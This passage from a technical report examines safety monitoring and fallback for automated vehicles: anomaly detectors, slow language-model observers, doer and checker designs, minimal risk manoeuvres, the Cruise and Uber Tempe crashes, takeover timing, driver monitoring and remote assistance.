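| BF16 (16 bits) | 485 ms | 51 of 66 (77.3%) | 84 of 180 |
| INT8 (8 bits) | 787 ms | 50 of 66 (75.8%) | 81 of 180 |
| NF4 (4 bits) | 436 ms | 7 of 66 (10.6%) | 18 of 180 |

NF4 saved 49 ms but missed nearly nine out of ten hazards. It still had the highest overall accuracy, 68.7%, because most cases were normal and it rarely raised an alarm. It also did slightly better than INT8 on single images of road damage. Developers who tested only on still images, or looked only at accuracy, would have chosen the most dangerous version. Quantization can also slow a model down, as it did with INT8, because the graphics card spends time converting numbers between formats.

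Runwal and colleagues set targets of at least 80% precision, at least 90% recall and a delay of at most one second, with a watchdog to enforce the limit. They report that the system meets the precision target but not the recall target. However, its 82.8% precision was measured with NF4 on still images. On video, the best version had 37.8% precision and met neither target. They say that the observer must not be the only safety layer.

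The half second also excludes the wait for images. The model examined sets of five frames taken one second apart, with a new set starting every two seconds. A hazard that appears just after one set ends could take almost two seconds to enter the next, bringing the total delay to almost 2.5 seconds. With that delay, a vehicle could stop in time only if the hazard appeared at least about 47 metres away at a speed of 50 km/h, or 134 metres away at 110 km/h. Runwal and colleagues also recommend waiting for several alarms in a row, which would lengthen the delay.

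### A fast detector and a slow interpreter

Two-speed designs try to combine a quick reaction with a better understanding of the scene. In Sinha and colleagues' 2024 system, the fast part turns a description of the visible objects into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares this vector with stored vectors from normal operation and raises an alarm if none are similar enough. The slow part, a large language model, then determines whether the anomaly is dangerous and, if so, which fallback to use. For a drone, the fallbacks might be landing at another site or hovering in a holding zone.

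The planner has to keep these options open while the language model works. It repeatedly calculates one path to the original goal and one to each fallback. The fallback paths must be identical for the first K time steps, where K is the longest time the language model may take. After an alarm, the drone follows this shared part, usually slowing down, so that it can still reach every fallback when the answer arrives. If the anomaly is harmless, the drone continues to its goal.

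In all 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the fallback that the language model had chosen. A planner that prepared fallbacks but did not account for the model's delay succeeded in 23% of cases, and one that began planning only after the danger was detected succeeded in 15%. The team also flew the system on a real drone, but its driving tests were simulated and covered only anomaly detection.

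The guarantee depends on the language model answering correctly and within the time limit. The limit in the simulation was 1.5 seconds, a figure from earlier work, but GPT-3.5 took an average of 3.10 seconds in the team's measurements, with a standard deviation of 0.85 seconds. Sinha and colleagues propose field tests to set a realistic limit, and leave to future work what the system should do after a timeout. For a road vehicle, the cautious default would be to treat a missing answer as a sign of danger.

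Slowing down can make even a long delay tolerable. Suppose a vehicle at 50 km/h detects an unknown object 60 metres ahead. At constant speed, it must start braking hard within 3.45 seconds, so an answer that takes one standard deviation longer than GPT-3.5's average would come too late. If the vehicle instead brakes gently at once, at 2 m/s², it stops after about 48 metres even without an answer. The slow model is then needed only to determine whether the vehicle can drive on.

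Driving cautiously after each alarm is practical only if the fast detector raises few false alarms. In several of the tests, Sinha and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of normal observations exceeded it, the same rate that produced a false alarm every two seconds in the earlier example. The language model takes about three seconds to answer, so it would be running almost constantly, and the vehicle would spend most of its time driving cautiously.

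The fast part also has to balance speed against accuracy. In simulated driving scenes with perfect object descriptions, a small language model that takes 28 ms detected 69% of anomalies, while a larger one that takes 320 ms detected 95%, both with a 5% false alarm rate. A detector that worked directly on images caught 86% at that rate, but it wrongly flagged 57% of normal scenes when its stored examples came from other routes.

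Later designs divide the work differently. Mao and colleagues use slow anomaly scores to correct a fast safety prediction, so the fast part never waits for them. Runwal and colleagues run the slow model continuously instead of waiting for an alarm, so it can catch anomalies that a fast detector would miss. In the drone system, such anomalies never reach the language model. But the driving software does not slow the vehicle while the slow model is working, so the model's whole delay adds to the stopping distance. A vehicle could use both methods by running the slow model regularly and also whenever a fast detector raises an alarm.

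There is little evidence for any of these designs on public roads. Runwal and colleagues tested their observer only on recorded images and video. The simulated drone acted on the slow model's output, but it flew at only about 2.5 metres per second, or 9 km/h.

### Hazards that a slow observer cannot help with

Runwal and colleagues justify their half-second delay by arguing that semantic anomalies, those that depend on the meaning of a scene, develop over seconds. This is true of an overturned truck visible from 200 metres away or a demonstration at the end of a street, but not of a person who steps out from behind a parked trailer. If the person appears 15 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h, the whole chain from camera to brakes has 0.21 seconds to respond, less than half the time the observer takes for inference alone. Debris falling from the vehicle in front, a car cutting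 in at close range and a sudden steering fault can leave similarly little time.

Such hazards need quick checks that do not interpret the scene, such as braking for any solid object that radar or lidar detects in the vehicle's path. Steering faults need a direct check of the controls. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h also helps, because it raises the permissible delay for the person 15 metres ahead from 0.21 to 1.28 seconds, a gain that no faster processor could provide at 50 km/h. A slow model could help here only before the person appears, for example by recognising parked trailers with children playing nearby and prompting the vehicle to slow down. The observer that Runwal and colleagues tested cannot do this yet, because its only response to an anomaly is to hand over to the fail-safe system.

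## What the vehicle does after an alarm

The table lists the main ways the driving software can respond to an alarm, from mildest to most severe, and the information each response needs.

| Response | Example | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore a doubtful sensor | Dirt covers one camera | Which sensor is unreliable, and whether others cover the same area |
| Widen margins | An unknown object lies beside the lane | Its rough position and size |
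| Slow down | The whole scene looks unfamiliar | Only that something is unusual |
| Ask for help | An object blocks the lane, and the vehicle can wait | Images and a position that a person can assess |
| Pull over | A sensor fails in light traffic | Which parts of the surroundings perception still describes reliably |
| Stop in the lane | The roadside offers no free space | Whether the lane ahead is clear, and what is following |
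| Brake hard | A solid object is close ahead | Its distance and position, within a fraction of a second |

A detector that gives one score to a whole image can justify slowing down or asking for help, but it can't show which side needs more room. Braking hard also requires an estimate of how far away the anomaly is. Pulling over is especially demanding because the vehicle has to drive across new ground using the same perception that the alarm suggests may be unreliable.

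Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, ranked its vehicles' responses to malfunctions in five "degraded states". The engineering firm Exponent lists them in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. In the mildest state, the vehicle finishes its shift. In the other four, from least to most serious, it completes its trip and returns for repair, pulls over, slows gradually to a stop away from junctions, or stops quickly in its lane. Cruise defined these states by "latched failures", malfunctions that stay registered once the system has detected them. A carpet on the road is not a malfunction, so it would not put the vehicle in a degraded state, and other software would have to choose the response.

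### The doer and the checker

One common architecture divides the work between a doer and a checker. The doer is the complex driving function, usually a set of neural networks. The checker tests the doer's output against a few simple rules and hands control to a safe fallback if the output breaks one. For example, it might reject any path that runs through a dense group of lidar points. The checker does not need to drive well, so it can be small enough for developers to verify much more strictly than the doer.

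This only works if the doer and the checker fail for different reasons. Suppose the doer makes a dangerous error in one encounter out of 10,000, and the checker misses one error in 100. If these failures are independent, an error gets past both in one encounter out of a million. But if low sun shining into a camera they share causes 20% of the doer's errors, and the checker misses all of those and 1% of the rest, it misses 20.8% of all errors, and one gets through in about every 48,000 encounters. Even a checker that caught all the other errors would only improve this to one in 50,000.

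*Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) describes ways to make components more diverse. Two components can do the same job by different methods, such as reconstructing the surroundings from stereo cameras and from lidar. Information can also come from outside the vehicle, for example from a traffic light that transmits its state. But components with different sensors may still fail together if their networks were trained on data from the same drives, and two planners may rely on the same faulty map.

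The vehicle also needs a rule for when its sources disagree. If it accepts every object that either of two sources reports, it misses fewer real objects but reacts to more false ones. Requiring both sources to agree has the opposite effect. With three or more sources, the vehicle can follow the majority.

### The Connected Dependability Cage

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to perception. Its design has two monitors, and each triggers a different change in the system.

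The Function Monitor compares the class, distance and dimensions of objects detected by several different neural networks. It compares only objects inside a "Safe Zone" around the vehicle, whose size and shape depend on speed, steering angle and braking distance. If the differences exceed limits set in a hazard analysis, the system excludes the deviating network and continues with the others. However, if every network misses the carpet, their object lists agree and this monitor raises no alarm.

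The Anomaly Monitor is meant to detect objects and behaviour that were absent from the training data, using autoencoders or similar networks. When it finds any, the system switches from all the neural networks to a fallback without machine learning. The fallback clusters neighbouring lidar points and fits a simple shape to each cluster, such as a rectangle for a vehicle or a cylinder for a pedestrian. The vehicle can then continue under restrictions or stop.

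The fallback uses a different method from the networks but may share a sensor with them. One of the networks in the tests also used lidar, so a lidar fault could disable both that network and the fallback. A carpet may also fit none of the expected shapes, and the fallback would then have to treat any unexplained cluster as an obstacle.

The team tested the monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, Germany. In one scene, a box with a poster of a car stood in the vehicle's path. The camera network classified it as a truck, while the lidar network assigned it no class. When the box entered the Safe Zone, the Function Monitor raised an alarm and the vehicle made an emergency stop. The comparison revealed the conflict but couldn't show which network was wrong, because two networks that disagree have no majority.

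In the other scene, a person lay on the road. The training data included pedestrians but not in this posture, and the Anomaly Monitor triggered an emergency stop. The team then retrained the perception network with the recording. When they repeated the scene, the network recognised the person and the monitor raised no alarm. This is weak evidence that the network would recognise people in other postures or places, because it had been retrained on the same scene. The absence of an alarm also does not show that the normal driving software would have stopped for the person.

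Aslam and colleagues describe their evaluation as qualitative and give no rates of missed anomalies or false alarms. They tested each monitor separately but did not validate the automatic switch to the fallback path, the design's central safety mechanism. They tested only two staged scenes, too few to justify the phrase "extensive vehicle testing" in their abstract.

### The minimal risk manoeuvre

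Both tests ended in an emergency stop, but many alarms leave time for a gentler one. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines a minimal risk manoeuvre as one that aims to minimise risks in traffic by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition. The resulting minimal risk condition is a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash".

The ADS must perform this manoeuvre when it reaches the boundary of its ODD or when a failure prevents it from driving. It has to bring the vehicle to a standstill in the safest possible place, taking traffic and the road into account, and signal its intention, for example with hazard lights. It must aim for a deceleration of no more than 4.0 m/s², although a severe failure permits harder braking. At that deceleration, the braking distance from 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) is

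v²/(2a) = 13.9² / (2 × 4.0) ≈ 24 m

and the stop takes about 3.5 seconds. From 110 km/h, it takes about 117 metres and 7.6 seconds.

The carpet would not necessarily require this manoeuvre. For an obstacle that appears suddenly, such as a lost load, the regulation instead requires an emergency response, such as braking or evasive steering, without the 4.0 m/s² limit. These provisions come from the original 2022 text, which the Commission amended in March 2026. According to a recital published by Europalov, aligning the regulation more closely with the UN framework required changes to several definitions.

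In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) argues that a "minimal risk condition" does not guarantee minimal risk, because the term only describes a stable, stopped vehicle. The newer UN term, "mitigated risk condition", implies less safety. But in April 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE noted that the UN text did not require manufacturers to report a vehicle that reached this condition in an unsafe place.

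### When stopping adds danger

A stopped vehicle can block a fire engine, stand on a level crossing or come to rest just beyond a bend. Braking can also cause a collision. Suppose a lorry follows the vehicle at 50 km/h, and its driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s². The lorry needs about 40 metres to stop. To avoid a collision, it must be at least 16 metres behind if the vehicle ahead brakes at 4 m/s², or 28 metres behind if that vehicle brakes at 8 m/s². The software should therefore take following traffic into account when it chooses between a gentle and a hard stop.

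In 2024, Cruise recalled 1,194 units of its driving system because a vehicle could brake unexpectedly when another vehicle or a cyclist approached from behind, according to *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024).

Moving out of traffic avoids some of these dangers, but the vehicle must detect what is around and beneath it. In San Francisco in October 2023, a Cruise vehicle pulled over without recognizing that a pedestrian was underneath it.

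### The Cruise crash of October 2023

The most detailed public account is Exponent's analysis, which Cruise commissioned and published with parts blacked out. Koopman reconstructed the sequence from this analysis and an accompanying report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. He advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

At about 9:29 pm on October 2, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan started side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian entered the crosswalk beyond the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The robotaxi kept accelerating because it predicted she would be out of its path. Its predictions for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them, but the software checked only for conflicts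 with the robotaxi's own path.

The Nissan hit the pedestrian at about 35 km/h and threw her into the robotaxi's lane, where she landed 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi reached her. Exponent calculated that an immediate braking command would have avoided contact, but that a human driver would probably not have reacted in time. The robotaxi began to brake only 0.25 seconds before it hit her at about 30 km/h, and its left front wheel ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and started moving again 0.05 seconds later.

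The software had detected a collision but located it incorrectly. The pedestrian was low and close to the vehicle, whose body partly hid her from the lidar, and the recorded object position did not match her actual one. The collision detection system classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the system selected between pulling over and staying put based on the type of road user, the point of impact and the estimated severity. Because of the incorrect classification, the vehicle performed an "outermost lane stop", a manoeuvre meant to reach a minimal risk condition away from traffic, instead of an emergency stop.

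A map error also contributed. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled, so the software did not classify the position as a suitable place to stop. According to Exponent, the response would have been the same if the system had recognized the object as a pedestrian more reliably, because the collision software treated everything except motor vehicles and large objects as a vulnerable road user.

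The robotaxi dragged the woman about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. A much simpler check of wheel rotation stopped the vehicle. Her body was resisting the vehicle's motion, and the left rear wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the others. This put the vehicle into a degraded state 5.8 seconds after the impact, and it stopped three seconds later. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres. The wheel check used no information about pedestrians, but it also did not depend on the software's mistaken interpretation of the collision.

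By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees had received information about the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise played or tried to play the full video in meetings with officials that day but did not mention the dragging in its initial briefings to regulators. Connection problems probably prevented some officials from seeing the video clearly. The firm found no proof of intent to mislead. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because of the omission about the dragging, as Cruise later acknowledged. The chief executive left, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce.

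On November 2, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles, but its vehicles had driven just over five million miles in total. Cruise said the robotaxi would have remained stationary if it had been running the new software.

### Deciding to drive on

Under the European Commission's 2022 rules, a stopped vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition only after self-checks, an on-board operator or a remote operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. After a crash, the vehicle may resume normal operation only after a similar confirmation that it is in a safe operational state.

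Self-checks alone can satisfy both rules, but they mainly reveal faults. Exponent found no hardware or software failure behind the San Francisco crash, so the robotaxi's components would probably have passed a check. The robotaxi was also still moving to reach a minimal risk condition, so a rule about leaving that condition would not have stopped it. Koopman proposes a stricter rule that would allow a vehicle to move after a collision only if its software has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be under the vehicle. Koopman also considers a short wait for remote assistance justified, even if it blocks traffic.

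A falling anomaly score is also weak evidence that the danger has passed. The score may fall because the vehicle has moved too close to the carpet for its sensors to detect it. The software should therefore store the carpet's last detected position and treat that space as occupied until a sensor confirms it is empty.

If the score hovers around the threshold, the vehicle may repeatedly stop and restart. Suppose it stops 10 metres from the carpet. Each time the alarm clears, it accelerates at 1 m/s² for two seconds before a new alarm makes it brake at 4 m/s². Each cycle moves it forward 2.5 metres, so it reaches the carpet after four cycles. Drivers behind it have to guess each time whether it will keep moving.

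Developers can reduce this risk by setting a lower threshold for clearing an alarm than for raising it, and by requiring the score to stay below the lower threshold for several seconds. They can also latch the alarm so that the vehicle cannot restart by itself. But if every alarm latched, the vehicle would block a lane after each false one, and Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxi blockages may have influenced Cruise's decision to move vehicles after a collision. A compromise would be to allow one automatic restart after a minor alarm and require a person's confirmation after a second alarm in the same place. After any collision with a possible pedestrian, the vehicle should wait for that confirmation before its first restart.

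## Safety drivers and fallback users in the vehicle

Many vehicles with automated functions still carry a person who is supposed to take over when the software reaches its limits. An alarm that suits one kind of user can be useless to another, because the two may be doing different things when it sounds.

| Role | Before the alarm | What the alarm must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Driver of an assistance system (Level 2) | Must watch the road throughout | An immediate prompt to steer or brake; an attentive driver already knows the scene |
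| Fallback user (Level 3) | May look away, for example at a film on the vehicle's display | Several seconds, an unmistakable request to drive, and time to take in the traffic |
| Test driver of a robotaxi | Must watch the road and the software | The earliest sign that the software is unsure, and where the problem is |

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), an international rule for Level 2 systems from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), leaves responsibility with the driver at all times and acknowledges that the system may not recognise some conditions. China's draft Level 2 standard similarly stresses that drivers must remain actively engaged, according to China Daily's *China seeks public opinion on national standard for L2 driver assistance systems* (2026).

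For all three kinds of user, a bare "take over" alert leaves out the reason. A person who looks up and sees an apparently clear road may spend the first second searching for the danger. If the detector locates the anomaly, the display can show where it is.

### What the rules give a fallback user

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and separate the two directions of traffic. To return control to the driver, the system issues a "transition demand" and switches off any film or game on the vehicle's displays. It must escalate the demand within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the system must keep driving for at least 10 seconds after the demand began before it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre. It may start the manoeuvre immediately only if there is a severe failure.

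The driver gets at least 10 seconds to respond, but the vehicle must issue the takeover demand early enough to stop before a planned event, such as a motorway exit, even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h it covers 361 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s², so it must issue the demand at least 524 metres before the exit.

The system can rarely give that much notice of a carpet on the road. The regulation classes a load falling from a truck as an unplanned event, so the system must issue the demand as soon as it detects one. But at 110 km/h, a carpet detected 100 metres away is only 3.3 seconds ahead, so the system must brake by itself, and the fallback user can do nothing useful. The regulation requires an emergency manoeuvre once braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent a collision. At this speed, that point comes 93 metres before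 the carpet, about a quarter of a second after detection.

China's 2026 standard for Levels 3 and 4 also requires a minimal risk manoeuvre if the fallback user fails to take over. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Level 3 vehicle must be able to change lanes during this manoeuvre and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The UN regulation requires a lane change only from systems capable of one, so a simpler system may stop in its lane. The GlobalAutoRegs summary of the Chinese standard gives no takeover time in seconds.

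### Why an average takeover time is not enough

Takeover times have a lower limit, since nobody can react instantly, but no upper limit. A few people take a very long time because they are asleep, have turned round to a child or do not understand the request, and the average is a poor guide to these long delays.

Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for reaction times, with a median of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.6 on the logarithmic scale. The mean is then 3.0 seconds, but about one person in eight needs more than 5 seconds and about one in 100 needs more than 10. If a fleet issues 10,000 takeover requests a day, about 100 of them go unanswered for 10 seconds. Allowing only the mean plus a small margin would therefore give a large share of users too little time. Even the 10 seconds in the UN rules are enough only if the vehicle can also stop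 by itself.

Experiments may also underestimate how long the slowest drivers need to take over. Participants in a simulator study of takeovers know that a request is likely, whereas a commuter may not have had one for months.

The quality of a takeover matters as well as its speed. Someone can grab the wheel after one second and swerve into a car in the next lane. UNECE's lane-keeping rules partly address this. If the driver merely takes hold of the wheel after a request, the system may hand over control only if it also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. But a glance at the road does not prove that the driver has understood the traffic, so a takeover test needs to record what the driver does next, such as how hard they brake, whether they leave the lane and how close they come to other vehicles.

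### The Tempe crash of March 2018

A test driver is supposed to avoid these delays by watching constantly. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software registered as the SUV approached at about 71 km/h.

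| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
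| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Audible alert and plan to slow gradually |

The sensors detected the woman in good time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions. It therefore treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of which appeared to be standing still. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its test drivers for that situation.

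At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second to allow time for it to check the hazard or for the driver to take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The driver got no alert when the delay began. When it ended, the braking that the software was permitted to apply could no longer prevent the collision. In that case, the software was designed to alert the driver and slow the vehicle gradually instead of braking fully. The SUV hit the woman at 63 km/h.

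A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that even without the delay, if the SUV had begun braking 1.2 seconds before the crash, it would still have hit her at about 56 km/h, because Uber's limits made the braking build up slowly. Uber later removed the delay, allowed braking even when it could only soften an impact, and raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³. With that limit and the same maximum deceleration of 7 m/s², the impact speed would have been about 38 km/h.

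An earlier alert might have prevented the collision. About 19 minutes before the crash, the driver had taken control 3 seconds after the system announced that it was disengaging. If the software had alerted her when it changed the object's classification for the second time, 4.2 seconds before impact, the same reaction time would have left her about 22 metres. The SUV needed about 21 metres to stop with full braking, so the margin would have been very thin, and an alert for every object that changes class twice would probably cause many false alarms. Still, the unstable classification was a usable anomaly signal, and the software discarded it by deleting the object's history.

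Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, because the radars of the two systems interfered with each other and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its systems would have sounded the warning 2.5 seconds before impact and engaged the brakes at 1.4 seconds. They would have avoided the collision in 17 variants and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

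The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the SUV was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. Her last long glance began 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the woman and respond. It named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

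### Watching a system that seldom fails

The crash cannot be explained only by one person breaking a rule. Uber had caught 18 of its drivers using phones in the preceding months, although it rarely checked the cabin videos. Nearly all the monitoring drivers did on this route had also been unnecessary. Uber's vehicles had driven it about 50,000 times, and the driver herself had completed it 73 times in automated mode.

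Psychologists call the resulting lapse automation complacency. The NTSB cites evidence of it from simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People detect failures less reliably when the system seldom fails, though the effect is weaker in simple tasks. The board summarizes the research as showing that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. UNECE similarly notes in its Level 2 regulation that ordinary drivers tend to supervise less as the system gets better.

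Improving the software can partly undo the benefit of having a person watch it. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error every 10 hours and its driver misses 5% of them, so one error gets past both every 200 hours. Developers then reduce the errors to one every 1,000 hours, but the driver, who now sees almost none, misses half. One error now gets past both every 2,000 hours, which is only a tenfold improvement even though the software makes 100 times fewer errors.

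A second person in the vehicle can make testing safer. Until autumn 2017, Uber's test vehicles carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. The company then gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more vehicles. The NTSB concluded that the change removed a layer of safety and gave the remaining driver more to do. After the crash, Uber returned to two people.

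### Driver-monitoring cameras

Uber's SUV had a camera facing the driver, but it only recorded. A system that analysed the images in real time and warned after 3 seconds of looking down would have sounded seven times in the three minutes before the crash. Any of these warnings could have led the vehicle to end the test or call in a supervisor. The last warning, about 3 seconds before impact, might have come too late on its own. Such a camera is useful mainly because it can reveal a driver's habit of looking down before an emergency occurs.

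The camera should monitor different things depending on the person's role. For a Level 2 driver, UNECE requires the system to check for hands on the wheel, eyes on the road or both, to warn a disengaged driver, and to stop the vehicle if the driver doesn't respond. But UNECE acknowledges in the regulation that current monitoring cannot directly assess cognitive disengagement, so it may miss a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

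A fallback user is allowed to look away, so the camera must check that they could take over. UNECE's lane-keeping rules require at least two signs of availability within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. Without them, the system gives a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, the system must issue a transition demand. A driver who falls asleep just after the last sign could therefore sleep for 55 seconds before the minimal risk manoeuvre begins, while a vehicle at 130 km/h travels about 2 kilometres. This is acceptable only because the system can still drive. A driver absorbed in a film also passes the test, but may need longer to understand the road than one who was looking out of the window.

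Cameras seem well worth having in all three roles. They detect sleep, absence and long glances away from the road, which are common and dangerous, but they do not make a bored observer attentive.

### What a safety argument can count on

Drivers get no alarm for an anomaly that the detector misses, so multiplying the detector's failure rate by the driver's, as safety arguments often do, can understate the risk. Suppose a detector in a Level 2 vehicle misses 10% of dangerous anomalies, and its driver fails to respond in time to 10% of alarms. If the driver is inattentive and notices only 20% of the anomalies that the detector misses, 8% of all anomalies go unhandled without an alarm. In another 9%, the alarm sounds but the driver doesn't respond in time. The total is 17%, whereas multiplying the two failure rates gives 1%.

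Developers can reasonably credit a Level 2 driver with catching some of the hazards that are plainly visible for several seconds, but the rate should be measured after long, uneventful drives because a legal duty to watch doesn't show how often people do. They can credit a fallback user with handling events that leave at least the full takeover time, provided that the vehicle can stop safely if the user doesn't respond. They should not credit either person with handling a carpet that appears 3 seconds ahead, or a fallback user with handling any anomaly that the system fails to report.

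A test driver can make a robotaxi trial safer if someone checks that the driver is watching the road, limits the length of shifts and keeps the vehicle's other safety systems switched on. But the driver also makes the results harder to interpret, because a trial without collisions does not show that the vehicle would have avoided them on its own. Each time the driver brakes, the developers have to work out what the software would have done alone.

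## Remote operators

A driverless robotaxi can get help from a remote assistant in an operations centre, which may be on another continent. Unlike a test driver, the assistant usually does not monitor a particular vehicle and has seen nothing of the trip before a request arrives.

### One request, from alarm to resolution

Suppose a robotaxi meets the roll of carpet on a city street. Its detector reports an unknown object, and the vehicle stops a few metres short of it. The only way past crosses a solid line into the next lane, and the software cannot determine whether to take it, so the vehicle requests help. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey began investigating how companies handle such requests, and seven US companies described their practices in letters to him. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compares the remote operator's job to that of a dispatcher who advises a human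 driver.

At Motional, a robotaxi company, a vehicle's request for remote help includes the vehicle's own proposed plan. Waymo's software assigns each request to an available remote assistant who is certified for that kind of task. The task may be as simple as checking whether the cabin is clean or as demanding as suggesting a path around an obstacle.

The assistant then looks at the scene. Zoox, another robotaxi company, gives its staff a tool that shows what the vehicle's sensors detect and the software's planned next move. Motional's staff can view the exterior camera and sensor feeds but can't see into the cabin. The assistant recognises the carpet, sees that the next lane is free, and approves the plan or suggests another path.

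The vehicle keeps control of its own driving while it waits for an answer. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. The carpet won't move, so the vehicle blocks the lane until the answer comes, on average within "a matter of seconds". The vehicle then checks the suggested path against its current sensor data and can delay or refuse it. In one case Waymo filmed, a vehicle waited because a cyclist was about to enter the path. If Motional's staff cannot solve a problem remotely, the vehicle stays in a minimal risk condition, and the company may send someone to the scene.

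Remote operators receive different kinds of requests as the software improves. Motional reports that unusual static obstacles, such as a carpet, accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. These percentages do not show whether the total number of requests fell.

### Four remote roles and the effect of delay

Companies and lawmakers use "remote operator" for several jobs, and network delay affects each of them differently.

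| Role | What the remote person does | Who drives | Effect of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watches vehicles and looks for problems | The ADS | The person notices a problem late |
| Assistance | Answers a question or suggests a path | The ADS | The advice may be out of date |
| Remote driving | Steers, brakes and accelerates | The remote person | Every correction comes late |
| Remote termination | Orders the ADS to end its operation | The ADS, until the vehicle has stopped | The vehicle drives on until the order arrives |

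Delay is most dangerous in remote driving. Suppose the camera images take 250 ms to reach the driver, the driver takes one second to react, and the command takes 250 ms to reach the vehicle. If the vehicle then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs about 45 metres to stop from 50 km/h, 9 metres from 16 km/h (10 mph) and 1.4 metres from 3 km/h (2 mph). A low speed limit is therefore the main protection. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. It adds that no research or federal standard has established a corresponding limit for remote assistance.

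The network accounts for only a small part of the delay in remote assistance. If an answer takes five seconds, a cyclist at 20 km/h travels 28 metres before it arrives. Cutting the network delay by 100 ms in each direction would shorten that distance by about one metre. Even with a faster network, the vehicle has to check the advice again, because the scene may have changed while the assistant was thinking.

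That check has limits. All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. But in a case the NTSB investigated, a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A vehicle can check whether a path is free of obstacles, but it is much less able to catch a remote assistant's error about what a scene means, which may be what it requested help with.

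Remote operators can safely monitor vehicles with a delay of a second or two if the safety concept does not rely on them to prevent collisions. If it does, the delay adds to their reaction time, and they have the same difficulty staying vigilant as test drivers, with several vehicles to watch instead of one. Waymo says that its assistants do not monitor vehicles at all. A termination order that never arrives is worse than a late one, so the vehicle also needs to stop by itself when the connection fails. The order should start a controlled stop, because cutting the power could leave the vehicle in the middle of a junction.

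### What Waymo and Tesla disclosed

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles. The 70 include its Event Response Team, senior staff who deal with collisions and the police (Waymo, 2026). The total workforce is larger, because covering 70 posts around the clock takes nearly 300 people who each work 40 hours a week.

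Waymo has remote assistance centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines, but the whole Event Response Team is in the United States. The median one-way delay is about 150 ms for the US centres and 250 ms for the Philippine centres. Waymo argues that network routing matters more than physical distance, since its two US locations are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. Markey's office replies that the overseas delay is two-thirds longer. Both are right, but an extra 100 ms matters little when a vehicle is stopped and waiting for help.

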